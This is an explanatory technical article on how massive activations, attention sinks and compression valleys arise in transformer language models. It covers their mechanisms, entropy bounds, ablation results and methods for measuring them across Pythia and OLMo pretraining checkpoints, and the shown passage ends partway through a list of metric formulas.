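# How massive activations, attention sinks and representation compression emerge during language-model pretraining

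## What are massive activations, attention sinks and compression valleys?

Massive activations, attention sinks and compression valleys are three patterns found inside large language models. A massive activation is a single number in the model's working state that is hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical number around it. An attention sink is a piece of the input, usually the first, that receives a large share of the model's attention regardless of its meaning. A compression valley is a run of middle layers in which a few directions account for nearly all of the model's representation of a text. Researchers described the three separately between 2023 and 2025, in models of many sizes and from many developers. All three are absent when a model is initialised and arise during training.

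### How a transformer processes text

Most current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries in Llama 2, an open model from Meta). An embedding table then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to each token's vector. These continually updated vectors make up the residual stream. Each slot in a vector is a channel, and the number in a slot is an activation. Pythia-410M, a small open model used very often in this research, has 24 layers and 1,024 channels, so a ten-token sentence has 10,240 activations after every layer.

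A layer consists of two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector on its own. In the common pre-norm design, each block first normalises its input, which means rescaling each vector to a standard length, and then adds its output to the original, unscaled vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the full arithmetic for the Llama models. Stripped down, one forward pass looks like this:

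```
stream = embed(tokens)                 one vector per token
repeat for every layer:
    stream = stream + attention(normalise(stream))
    stream = stream + feed_forward(normalise(stream))
scores = output_head(normalise(stream))    one score per vocabulary entry
```

Blocks only add to the stream, so if an early block adds a very large number, it stays there until a later block adds its opposite. Normalisation protects the inside of each block from that number but does not shrink it in the stream.

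Each attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of the tokens available to it. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Because the weights always sum to one, the head must spread that full weight over the available tokens even when none of them is relevant.

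Because the model is trained to predict the next token, a causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, always with weight one, and it is the only token that every other token can attend to.

### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues gave the first systematic description of massive activations. They fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and examined the residual stream at a middle layer. Among roughly 40,000 activations, the largest had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median was 0.2.

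Their rule counts an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. Four activations in LLaMA2-7B qualify. The fifth largest, at 156.9, meets the first condition but not the second. They call the definition loose, and in a small or half-trained model the fixed floor of 100 could exclude activations that are very large relative to their layer. For example, a value of 80 in a layer whose median is 0.05 would not count, although it is 1,600 times the median.

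The four values occur in only two channels and on only two tokens, the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and then fade. The affected tokens vary by model. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations only on the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

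Massive activations hardly change with the input text. Over 100 long sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the four values to zero at the layer where they first appear raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead changed almost nothing. The trained model therefore depends on these values as constants.

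Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022. Outlier features are whole channels with fairly large values on many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 of them in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these channels carried massive activations.

### Attention sinks

The name "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, who wanted models to keep working on endless text. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache as it generates, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. When they tried this with Llama-2-13B on a long book, keeping the latest 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158, while keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 gave 5.40.

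Four words from the opening of a book can hardly matter that much to a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. To check, the researchers replaced the four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity came out at 5.60. Position was doing the work, then, rather than meaning. Their explanation starts from softmax: attention that a head has no use for must still go somewhere, and the earliest tokens are the ones every later token can reach. (The general pattern is older than the name. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, trace it back to BERT, an earlier kind of language model whose heads often concentrated on the special markers that separate pieces of text.)

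Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if its average attention to the first token exceeded 0.3. In the finished LLaMA3-8B model, 99% of heads met this threshold, and 91% still did when the input was a string of random tokens. They also found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, so a head that puts most of its attention on that token adds little to the residual stream.

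"First token" here means the token at position 0. Some papers call it BOS, after the special beginning-of-sequence symbol that many models have, but the first token isn't always that symbol. Developers usually join training documents end to end and cut the result into equal chunks, so a chunk may well start mid-sentence.

### Compression valleys

The third phenomenon concerns all the token vectors of a text taken together. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, stacked these vectors into a matrix at each layer and measured how evenly the matrix spreads over different directions. This matrix-based entropy is high when many directions contribute and low when a few dominate. In Pythia-410M it drops sharply in the middle layers, and they named this dip the compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*,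 found that the entropy fell as low as 0.02 bits in LLaMA3-8B. An entropy of zero would mean that all the vectors lie along a single direction.

Not every language model has a pronounced valley. Skean and colleagues found that BERT, whose tokens can attend both forwards and backwards, kept high entropy throughout, and that Mamba, which is not a transformer, had a flatter curve than Pythia. Within the Pythia family, the valley was deeper in larger models. An image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture also had a valley, but four image models with other training objectives did not. Skean and colleagues concluded that the cause is training to predict a sequence in order, rather than anything particular to language.

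Their other results suggest that the valley is not a loss of information. When they used each layer's vectors as input for 32 standard tasks such as classification and clustering, some middle layer nearly always beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. Low entropy can occur because the tokens have become alike, but also because one vector is vastly longer than the rest. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use this second cause to connect the valley to massive activations.

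### Why engineers care

Quantisation saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits, but extreme values make it less accurate. An evenly spaced 8-bit scale wide enough for 2,622 has steps of about 20, so a typical value of 0.2 rounds to zero. The streaming experiment showed that cache management also has to keep the sink tokens. Training can fail too. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold (about 65,500), which produced infinities and unusable gradients. According to Su and colleagues, several recent models, including Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS, have components that reduce or absorb attention sinks.

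### Training steps and checkpoints

Pretraining is the long first phase of a model's training, and it starts from random weights. At each step, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given step.

Most developers publish only the final checkpoint of a training run. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models so that others could study how language models change during training. Each training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps and about 300 billion tokens. The checkpoints include the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on by doubling up to 512, and then every thousandth step. Models of different sizes were trained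 on the same data in the same order. The OLMo family also has public checkpoints, but they start later. The earliest for OLMo 1B comes after 2 billion tokens, which a Pythia model reaches after about a thousand steps.

A finished model's weights don't show how these phenomena developed during training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) classified the 128 attention heads of Pythia 1B at a series of checkpoints. A head counted as a first-token head if the first token was its strongest preference and received more than 30 times the head's average attention elsewhere. There were no such heads at step 1 or step 512, and 74 at the end of training. The final weights alone would identify the 74 heads, but not when they formed or whether they formed together or one at a time.

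Attention heads also change roles during pretraining. Xu tracked induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The induction heads present when this ability first formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third, and some of the early ones had become attention sinks.

It is harder still to find out why a feature arose. Zeroing four numbers in LLaMA2-7B proves that the finished model depends on them. But the rest of the network adapted to those numbers over much of its training, so it would probably fail without them even if they had begun as an accident of optimisation. To separate a cause from a by-product, researchers need to see which came first or retrain the model with something changed. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) takes the second approach, comparing models with the Pythia-410M architecture trained with and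 without a gate, a learned control that can turn down the output of attention. During training, attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers of the ordinary model but stayed much lower in the gated one.

Results like these make it hard to call the phenomena simply "learned" or simply "architectural", and the literature uses both words. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude from the Pythia checkpoints that the organisation is learned early. But they also take the fact that it sets in at layer 5 of Pythia-410M for every input as a sign of an architectural mechanism. Both can be true, since an architecture may make a feature likely, or determine where it forms, without the feature existing before training. The open questions are whether this organisation is learned, when in training it appears, and how much of it the architecture fixes in advance.

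## How can one oversized token produce both a sink and compression?

In a trained model, massive activations, attention sinks and compression can all arise because the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. This gives the token an unusual vector in the earliest layers, and a feed-forward block then amplifies the difference into a massive activation. The token then acquires a nearly constant key that many heads' queries match, which produces the sink. Its vector also becomes so long that it outweighs all the others combined, which lowers the matrix-based entropy. The drop in entropy follows mathematically from the vector's length, while the sink depends on what individual heads have learned.

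### How the first token becomes oversized

The first token can attend only to itself, so every head returns that token's own value vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun et al.) points out that the whole attention block then amounts to multiplication by the same matrix for every prompt. For later tokens, the output is an average that depends on the context.

Averaging also shortens vectors, because the parts in which they differ partly cancel. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, modelled value vectors as having length one and sharing a common component of squared length a², with the rest pointing in random directions. The expected squared length of a head's output is then:

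```
a² + (1 − a²) × (sum of the squared attention weights)
```

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 and its output keeps the full length of 1. If a² is 0.25, the output of a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions has an expected squared length of 0.325. Real models show a milder decline. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average length of the attention output was 0.87 at position 0, 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64.

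If isolation is what matters, any isolated token should become a sink. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* by preventing the token at position 10 in Llama-2-7B from attending to earlier tokens. Later tokens could still attend to it, and it became a new sink. The same happened in Llama-3-8B. They also turned the token into a sink without changing the attention mask, by amplifying the difference between its attention output and the average value vector. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink. This suggests that the later blocks don't respond to the output vector's length alone, although Peng and colleagues describe the difference in length as the signal that the feed-forward blocks detect.

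Sun and colleagues use "step-up block" for the block that writes the massive activation into the residual stream, and "step-down block" for the late block that removes it. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks, and the even-numbered ones are feed-forward.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
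| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block. In the Llama and Qwen models, such a block contains thousands of hidden units. Each unit i compares the normalised input h with two learned directions, a gate direction g and an "up" direction u, multiplies the two results, and adds a learned vector w to the output in proportion:

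```
output = sum over i of   w_i × SiLU(g_i · h) × (u_i · h)
```

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into nearly zero. When its input is large and positive, each term is a product of two quantities that grow in proportion to h, so the output grows with the square of h.

Sun and colleagues found that a single direction s accounts for nearly all of this growth in the channels of Llama 2 7B that carry massive activations. The output in those channels is roughly λ(s · h)², where λ is a very large constant and h is the token's normalised vector. Because normalisation fixes the length of h, the output depends only on the angle between h and s. A token whose cosine with s is 0.5 gets 100 times the output of one whose cosine is 0.05. The affected channels share nearly the same s, so they become massive together and in fixed proportions.

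Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this account in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They examined six models and found that SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged in only one of them. They found instead that one input channel acts as a trigger, which in Llama 3.2 1B is channel 894. In one of their random five-token inputs, this channel had a value of 8.8 on the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 on the other four, and no other channel of the first token reached 2. They then fed the step-up block random vectors that didn't come from any text. Moving the largest value into channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into channel 0 or channel 1742 did not.

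The growth is still quadratic in their account. When the trigger value x is large, SiLU passes the units whose gate weight on that channel has the same sign as x and shuts off the rest, so the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. In Llama 3.2 1B, a single hidden unit supplies almost all of that vector. Li and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Llama 2 7B, where hidden unit 7890 responds strongly to the first token and writes mainly into a few channels, including channel 2533.

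The normalisation step can contribute too, because in practice it also multiplies each channel by a learned scale. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, located the jump in Qwen3-4B at layer 7. The normalisation before that layer's feed-forward block enlarged the first token more than the others, and the block itself produced most of the remaining amplification.

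This hardly depends on which token comes first. Sun and colleagues placed every token in a model's vocabulary at position 0 in turn and counted how many developed massive activations. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% did, but the same tokens rarely did at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings were still close to their initial random values, probably because training had seldom updated them.

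Other model families rely more on the beginning-of-sequence symbol. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models have massive activations only when the input includes that symbol. Peng and colleagues found that removing it from Mistral-7B's input cut the sink rate from 87% to 2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sink rate fell only from 94% to 89%, and it hardly changed from the third layer onwards.

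Full stops and line breaks can become massive much as the first token does. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens' embeddings line up closely with the learned scales of the normalisation step, so they come out of it unusually large. In several early heads, such a token then attends mostly to itself, whatever precedes it. Its attention output is therefore almost as independent of other tokens as the first token's, and the step-up block amplifies it in the same way.

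### How its key attracts attention

The middle blocks barely change the massive activation, because their additions to the same channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The attention heads, however, receive the vector after normalisation, which removes its large magnitude.

Llama 2 7B represents each token as a vector with 4,096 channels. If one value is 2,000 and all the others are 0.5, normalisation without learned scales rescales the vector to a length of 64, so the large value becomes about 64 and the others about 0.016. Nearly all the differences between this token and another massive token were in those other channels, so the two vectors become almost identical. Sun and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of different massive tokens varied before the step-up block and had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. Shi and colleagues found the same stability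 in Qwen3-4B across inputs from different tasks.

A head computes a token's key by multiplying this normalised vector by a learned matrix. With only a few channels active, the key is a combination of a few rows of that matrix and is nearly the same for every prompt, so a head can learn to produce queries that match it. Sun and colleagues found that in the heads with sinks, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In a head without a sink, the queries were about equally far from both.

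A token doesn't need an enormous lead in attention score to become a sink. Suppose a token can attend to 100 positions and the first token's score exceeds each of the others by 5. Softmax then gives the first token about 60% of the attention. With a lead of 3, it would get about 17%, which is below the usual 30% threshold for a sink.

Once the massive activation dominates the normalised vector, doubling the activation leaves the key practically unchanged, so the sink stops growing with it. Any further increase in attention has to come from the learned query and key matrices.

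Sinks can also form in other ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the first-token sink in that older model to three components: a learned constant in the queries, the way the first feed-forward block processes the position signal, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. Models trained with different normalisation can also keep their sinks without massive activations.

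Near the output, the step-down blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign into the affected channels, which cancels the massive activation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the average length of the other tokens' vectors also rises, starting around 40% to 60% of the way through the network. The first token's vector goes from over 1,000 times the length of the others to less than 10 times, and the compression valley ends.

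### Why one long vector lowers the entropy

If the token vectors are the rows of a matrix, its squared singular values are the amounts of the vectors' total squared length that lie along perpendicular directions, starting with the direction that captures the most. Dividing each amount by the total gives the shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the matrix-based entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that the largest squared singular value, σ₁², satisfies

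```
σ₁² ≥ M + αR
```

The proof starts from the definition of σ₁² as the largest sum of the rows' squared projections onto a single direction. Along the first token's direction, its own squared projection is M and those of the other tokens add up to αR. The maximum must be at least this total, so σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

All the squared singular values together add up to M + R, so the top direction's share is at least p = (M + αR)/(M + R). The entropy is highest when the remainder spreads evenly over the other directions. If there are r directions in all, and p is at least 1/r, this gives an upper limit:

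```
entropy ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)
```

For example, take a text of 100 tokens in which the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900, a ratio of about 101. Even if no other token shares the first token's direction at all, the top direction holds at least 99% of the total. The entropy is at most 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits), while the maximum for 100 directions is 4.61. The same calculation for shorter first tokens shows how quickly the limit tightens:

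| Length of first token | M/R | Smallest possible top share | Highest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 2.98 |
| 300 | 9.09 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The limit also depends on the number of tokens in the text, because each additional token increases R. With 999 other tokens instead of 99, a first token of length 1,000 allows an entropy of up to 0.93 nats. Entropies from prompts of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

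Real models come close to this limit. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that it nearly matched the measured entropy in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, averaged over 100 texts. αR was small compared with M in those layers, so the low entropy came from the length of one vector rather than from all the tokens pointing the same way. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) also reports that the normalised entropy of an ordinary constant-width model fell to nearly zero in the middle layers.

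In such a case, we can learn little about the other tokens from the entropy. The highest value in the last row of the table, 0.10 nats, is for 99 ordinary tokens spread evenly over 99 different directions. Their representations are compressed about as little as possible, but the text as a whole would still appear to collapse.

If the first token's vector grows to 100 times the length of the others during training, an entropy that includes that token has to fall. This explains why the two change together across the Pythia checkpoints, so they don't count as independent findings. An entropy computed without the first token would be a separate measurement. The sink rate is already separate, because the theorem concerns only the lengths and directions of the vectors, not queries or keys.

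The theorem assumes that only one token is massive. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge that real models may have several, but argue that a few massive tokens would still confine the representation to a few directions. Observations by Sun and colleagues suggest stronger compression, because if all the massive tokens have nearly the same direction after the step-up block, they add to α and one direction still dominates.

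### What happens when the massive activation is removed

The evidence that links massive activations to sinks comes mainly from ablations, experiments that delete part of a model's computation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in LLaMA3-8B and left the rest of the model as it was. The first token's vector then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' length. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the sink rate fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero. (The paper describes the entropy both as normalised and as measured in bits, so the contrast between the two values is more reliable than their absolute size.)

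The rise in entropy confirms that the compression in this model came mostly from one long vector. Entropy could have stayed low if the remaining vectors had been closely aligned with one another. The loss of the sinks is more informative because it doesn't follow from any theorem. But the ablation removes everything the block writes for the first token, including any contributions to other channels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the massive value.

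A second experiment comes closer to doing so. In Pythia-410M, the same researchers capped the largest value in the first token's vector at various levels. Lower caps raised the entropy and, less consistently, weakened the sinks.

In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the massive activation builds up in several stages rather than in a single step-up block. Removing one stage only partly reduced the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it. For Pythia-410M, removing all the stages meant ablating the feed-forward blocks of layers 0 and 5 to 7, counting from zero. Pythia's feed-forward blocks also produce the massive activation, but they lack the gate found in Llama and Qwen models, so the quadratic formula above doesn't directly apply to them.

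The correlations across layers fit this division between arithmetic and learning. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector with changes in entropy and the sink rate. The correlation averaged −0.9 across models for entropy (standard deviation 0.18) and 0.58 for the sink rate one layer later (standard deviation 0.25). LLaMA3-8B distorted the averages because its first token's vector is very long in almost every layer, which leaves little change to correlate. Still, the correlation is stronger for entropy, where the theorem makes the link nearly automatic, than for sinks.

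They report several exceptions. In some models, sinks persisted after an ablation removed the compression. In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector is already long when it leaves the embedding table, and the early layers create the imbalance by shortening the other tokens' vectors. GPT-OSS gives each head a built-in outlet for unwanted attention, yet it still develops massive activations and middle-layer sinks on the first token. The researchers suggest that the outlet cannot fully replace the massive activation because it has no value vector and so cannot add a constant to the head's output.

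### Sinks that form before the massive activation

In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) provide the clearest case in which the order is different. "Before" in the title refers to depth. They follow a prompt through the layers of a finished model and do not study training, so by an early sink they mean one in a shallow layer.

A sink was counted as formed at the first layer where at least half the heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention, averaged over the later tokens. In Qwen3-8B, using 50 prompts of 64 tokens, this happened at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40, counting from zero. The massive activation appeared at layer 6 for all 50. The order therefore matches the mechanism in the 40 prompts where the sink formed one layer after the activation, but not in the 10 where it formed three layers before.

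The result depends partly on how large an activation must be to count as massive. Yang and Song required the largest value to be 10,000 times the median, and any threshold from 2,000 to 20,000 gave the same layer. Lower thresholds picked up moderate outliers in earlier layers. These outliers might be enough to affect attention, because normalisation depends on how large each value is relative to the rest of the vector. In a vector with 4,096 channels, one value 100 times as large as all the others already makes up 71% of the squared length. The 10 early sinks therefore show that a sink doesn't always require a fully grown massive activation, but a smaller version of the same mechanism could still have produced them. They may also be peculiar to short prompts. When Yang and Song used 500 prompts of 256 tokens, 499 formed their sinks at layer 7.

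Their main finding is that singular values can help predict which prompts will soon form a sink. They compared prompts at the same layer of the same model, before any had formed one. Adding summaries of the singular values to measurements of current attention raised the average precision of the prediction from 0.857 to 0.913 for sinks one layer away. In a stricter comparison, the signal was clearest two to three layers before the sink. Its strength varied, and on 372 further Qwen3 prompts the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

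One experiment tested for a causal effect by altering only the singular values of a layer's output, after that layer had computed attention. It kept the average token vector and the singular directions fixed, and compared the results with those of random changes of the same size. Sinks in later layers changed in all three models tested, but in different ways. The change that naturally accompanies an approaching sink weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, while in GPT-OSS the pattern associated with strong sinks strengthened them. The spread of the token vectors therefore influences where attention goes, but more compression doesn't always mean a stronger sink.

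## How are these phenomena tracked across checkpoints?

Researchers track massive activations, attention sinks and compression by repeating the same measurements on checkpoints saved during training. They choose a model suite and which checkpoints to test, run every checkpoint on the same texts and record a few numbers at each layer. They then look for the onset interval, which runs from the last checkpoint without the phenomenon to the first one with it, and check whether it holds up when they change the inputs, threshold or training run. Papers differ at every stage, so two of them can report different onsets for the same phenomenon.

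### Choosing the checkpoints

If something emerges before a model's first public checkpoint, the public checkpoints can't show exactly when. OLMoE, an open model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, has no public checkpoint before 20 billion training tokens. Xu found induction heads already present at that checkpoint, so they could have formed at any point before then.

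He, Shen and colleagues (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026) reviewed the public checkpoint suites before studying how the output head develops. They wanted several checkpoints around step 1,000, so they chose Pythia and OLMo 2 7B. They did not use OLMo 3 because it has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000. The table below combines their review with Xu's figures for the older OLMo models and figures from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) for OLMo 3 and Apertus, an open Swiss model. The checkpoint spacing for OLMo 2 comes from its developer, AI2.

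| Suite | First checkpoint after initialisation | Later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14M to 12B | Step 1, 2.1M tokens | Doubling to step 512, then every 1,000 steps (154 in all, with step 0) |
| OLMo 2 7B | Step 150, about 0.6B tokens | At least every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | Step 1,000, 2B tokens | Next in Xu's sample: 10B tokens |
| OLMo 3 7B | Step 1,000, 4.2B tokens | About every 4B tokens |
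| OLMoE 1B-7B | Step 5,000, 20B tokens | Next in Xu's sample: 41B tokens |
| SmolLM3 | Step 40,000, 94B tokens | Every 40,000 steps |
| Apertus 8B | 210B tokens | About every 210B tokens |

Many studies use only some of the available checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 per model, roughly one every 20 billion tokens. On Pythia, that spacing puts the first trained checkpoint near step 9,500, almost 7% of the way through the run. That may be enough to track skills that develop over hundreds of billions of tokens, but it would miss anything that forms in the first few thousand steps. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used nine Pythia checkpoints, but none between steps 1 and 1,000, where nine more are public.

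He et al. measured how much a result can change when the first checkpoint analysed comes later in training. They described each row of Pythia-1B's output head as a sum of a few directions from a shared set of 24,576. They fitted this set to 32 checkpoints at once and classified each direction by how its strength changed over training. When the checkpoints started at step 0, 24.1% of the directions were strong early and then decayed. When they fitted a new set to 32 checkpoints from step 256 onwards, 0.02% did.

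The model was the same in both cases, but without the earliest checkpoints, the fitting procedure didn't find the early-decaying directions. Cutting off the left end of the curves doesn't explain the difference, because 25.4% of the original directions still counted as early-decaying when the researchers classified them from step 256 onwards.

OLMo 2 7B also had few early-decaying directions, and its first checkpoint comes at about the same token count as Pythia's step 256. The apparent difference between the two families could therefore be partly due to their different checkpoint schedules, although their remaining directions also behaved differently. The experiment was on the output head, but any method that fits one model to all the checkpoints together has the same risk.

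### Converting steps to tokens

A training step covers a different amount of text in different runs. For Pythia the conversion is:

```
tokens = steps × sequences per step × tokens per sequence
1,000 × 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152,000
```

Step 1,000 therefore comes after about 2.1 billion tokens, 0.7% of the way through the 143,000 steps. The next table compares it with the same step in a small LLaMA-style model that Gu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, and in OLMo 3 7B. OLMo 3 7B's first training stage ends at step 1,413,814, according to the checkpoint list in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

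| Run | Tokens per step | Tokens at step 1,000 | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small LLaMA-style model | 1M | 1B | 5% |
| Pythia | 2.1M | 2.1B | 0.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, first stage | 4.2M | 4.2B | 0.07% |

The learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, also follows a different schedule in each run. Most runs start with a warm-up period in which it rises from near zero. Pythia's lasts until step 1,430, but Gu and colleagues warmed up their small model for only 100 steps, so a step-1,000 checkpoint falls during warm-up in Pythia and 900 steps after it in the small model.

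Published token counts are worth checking. Xu's list of Pythia checkpoints gives 67 million tokens for step 64, but at 2,097,152 tokens per step the total is 134 million, the figure Xu uses elsewhere in the same paper.

A checkpoint from a long run also differs from a model whose full training run ended at the same token count. *EvoLM* (2025) compared complete runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general and mathematical tests. This doesn't affect the order of events within one run, but it complicates comparisons between a Pythia checkpoint and a small model retrained for an experiment.

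### Fixing the inputs

Every checkpoint should receive the same token sequences, all of the same length. Length matters because of the causal mask. An untrained head spreads its attention roughly evenly, so the token in the i-th place gives the first token about 1/i of its attention. Averaged over T tokens, the first token receives:

```
(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T) / T
```

If a head in an untrained model spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens, the first token receives an average attention of 0.024 for 256-token inputs, 0.074 for 64 tokens and 0.31 for nine tokens. With the usual threshold of 0.3, every head in an untrained model would therefore count as a sink on a nine-token prompt. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate of trained models also tends to fall as inputs get longer. They recommend a fixed input length and used 100 sequences of 64 tokens.

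The subject of the text matters much less. Gu and colleagues found negligible differences in the sink rate across 17 domains of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. But when they repeated a single token throughout the input, the sink rate fell to zero in Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. In these models, identical tokens at the start of an input have identical vectors at every layer, so they all develop massive activations and the attention spreads among them. GPT2-XL, which adds a learned position vector to each token, still had a sink rate of 62%.

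Xu also used artificial inputs, 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with a random pair of tokens whose first member reappeared at the end. These sequences make induction heads easy to detect, but Xu leaves open whether natural text would give the same timing.

The number of texts needed depends on the metric. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) averaged over ten passages. Their measure of massive activations varied by only 4% to 7% between passages, which gave a standard error of about 2%. However, they report only one value for this variation per model, and the variation may be larger around the onset of massive activations.

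Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used 7,500 maths problems for their main comparison of finished models but only one problem for the training checkpoints. One problem is probably enough to measure the length of the first token's vector, but it is weaker evidence for sinks, because they found that the sink rate varies with the prompt.

Researchers also have to decide whether to put a beginning-of-sequence symbol at position 0. It is unclear how much this choice matters, even for a single model. Peng and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's sink nearly disappeared without the symbol, but Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 75% in Mistral-7B on inputs of only random tokens. Because training chunks often start mid-document, many models seldom see any particular symbol at position 0. Pythia's tokenizer uses one symbol for both the beginning and the end of a text. If a study adds that symbol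 to its prompts, a rising sink rate could partly reflect what the model has learned about text boundaries. Measuring every checkpoint with and without the symbol would separate this effect from a sink that forms at position 0 regardless of the symbol.

### Running the checkpoints

Normalisation would shrink massive activations, so they have to be measured in the residual stream before it is applied. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measure them in each layer's output, after the attention and MLP blocks have both added to the stream.

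Researchers often run models with 16-bit numbers to save memory, but this can cause numerical errors both early and late in training. In early checkpoints of Pythia 1B, some attention values were too small for the usual 16-bit format, so dividing by them gave undefined results. Xu switched to 32-bit numbers for this model. Later in training, activations can reach 256 or more, and their squares then exceed the format's limit and become infinite. Vector lengths and singular values both involve squares, so they need 32-bit arithmetic even if the model runs in 16 bits.

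### Measuring massive activations

In the formulas below for this section's metrics, x₀ to x₍T₋₁₎ are the T token vectors at one layer, and h contains all their activations. A[t, j] is the attention from token t to token j in one head, and the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of token vectors.

```
maximum-to-median ratio = max |h| / median |h|
first-token norm ratio  = |x_0|² / (|x_1|² + ... + |x_(T-1)|²)

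sink score of a head    = average of A[t, 0] over all t
sink rate               = share of heads with sink score above 0.3
selectivity ratio       = A[t, target] / average of A[t, j] over other j

p_i                     = σ_i² / (sum of all σ_j²)
matrix-based entropy    = −Σ p_i ln p_i
effective rank          = exp(matrix-based entropy)
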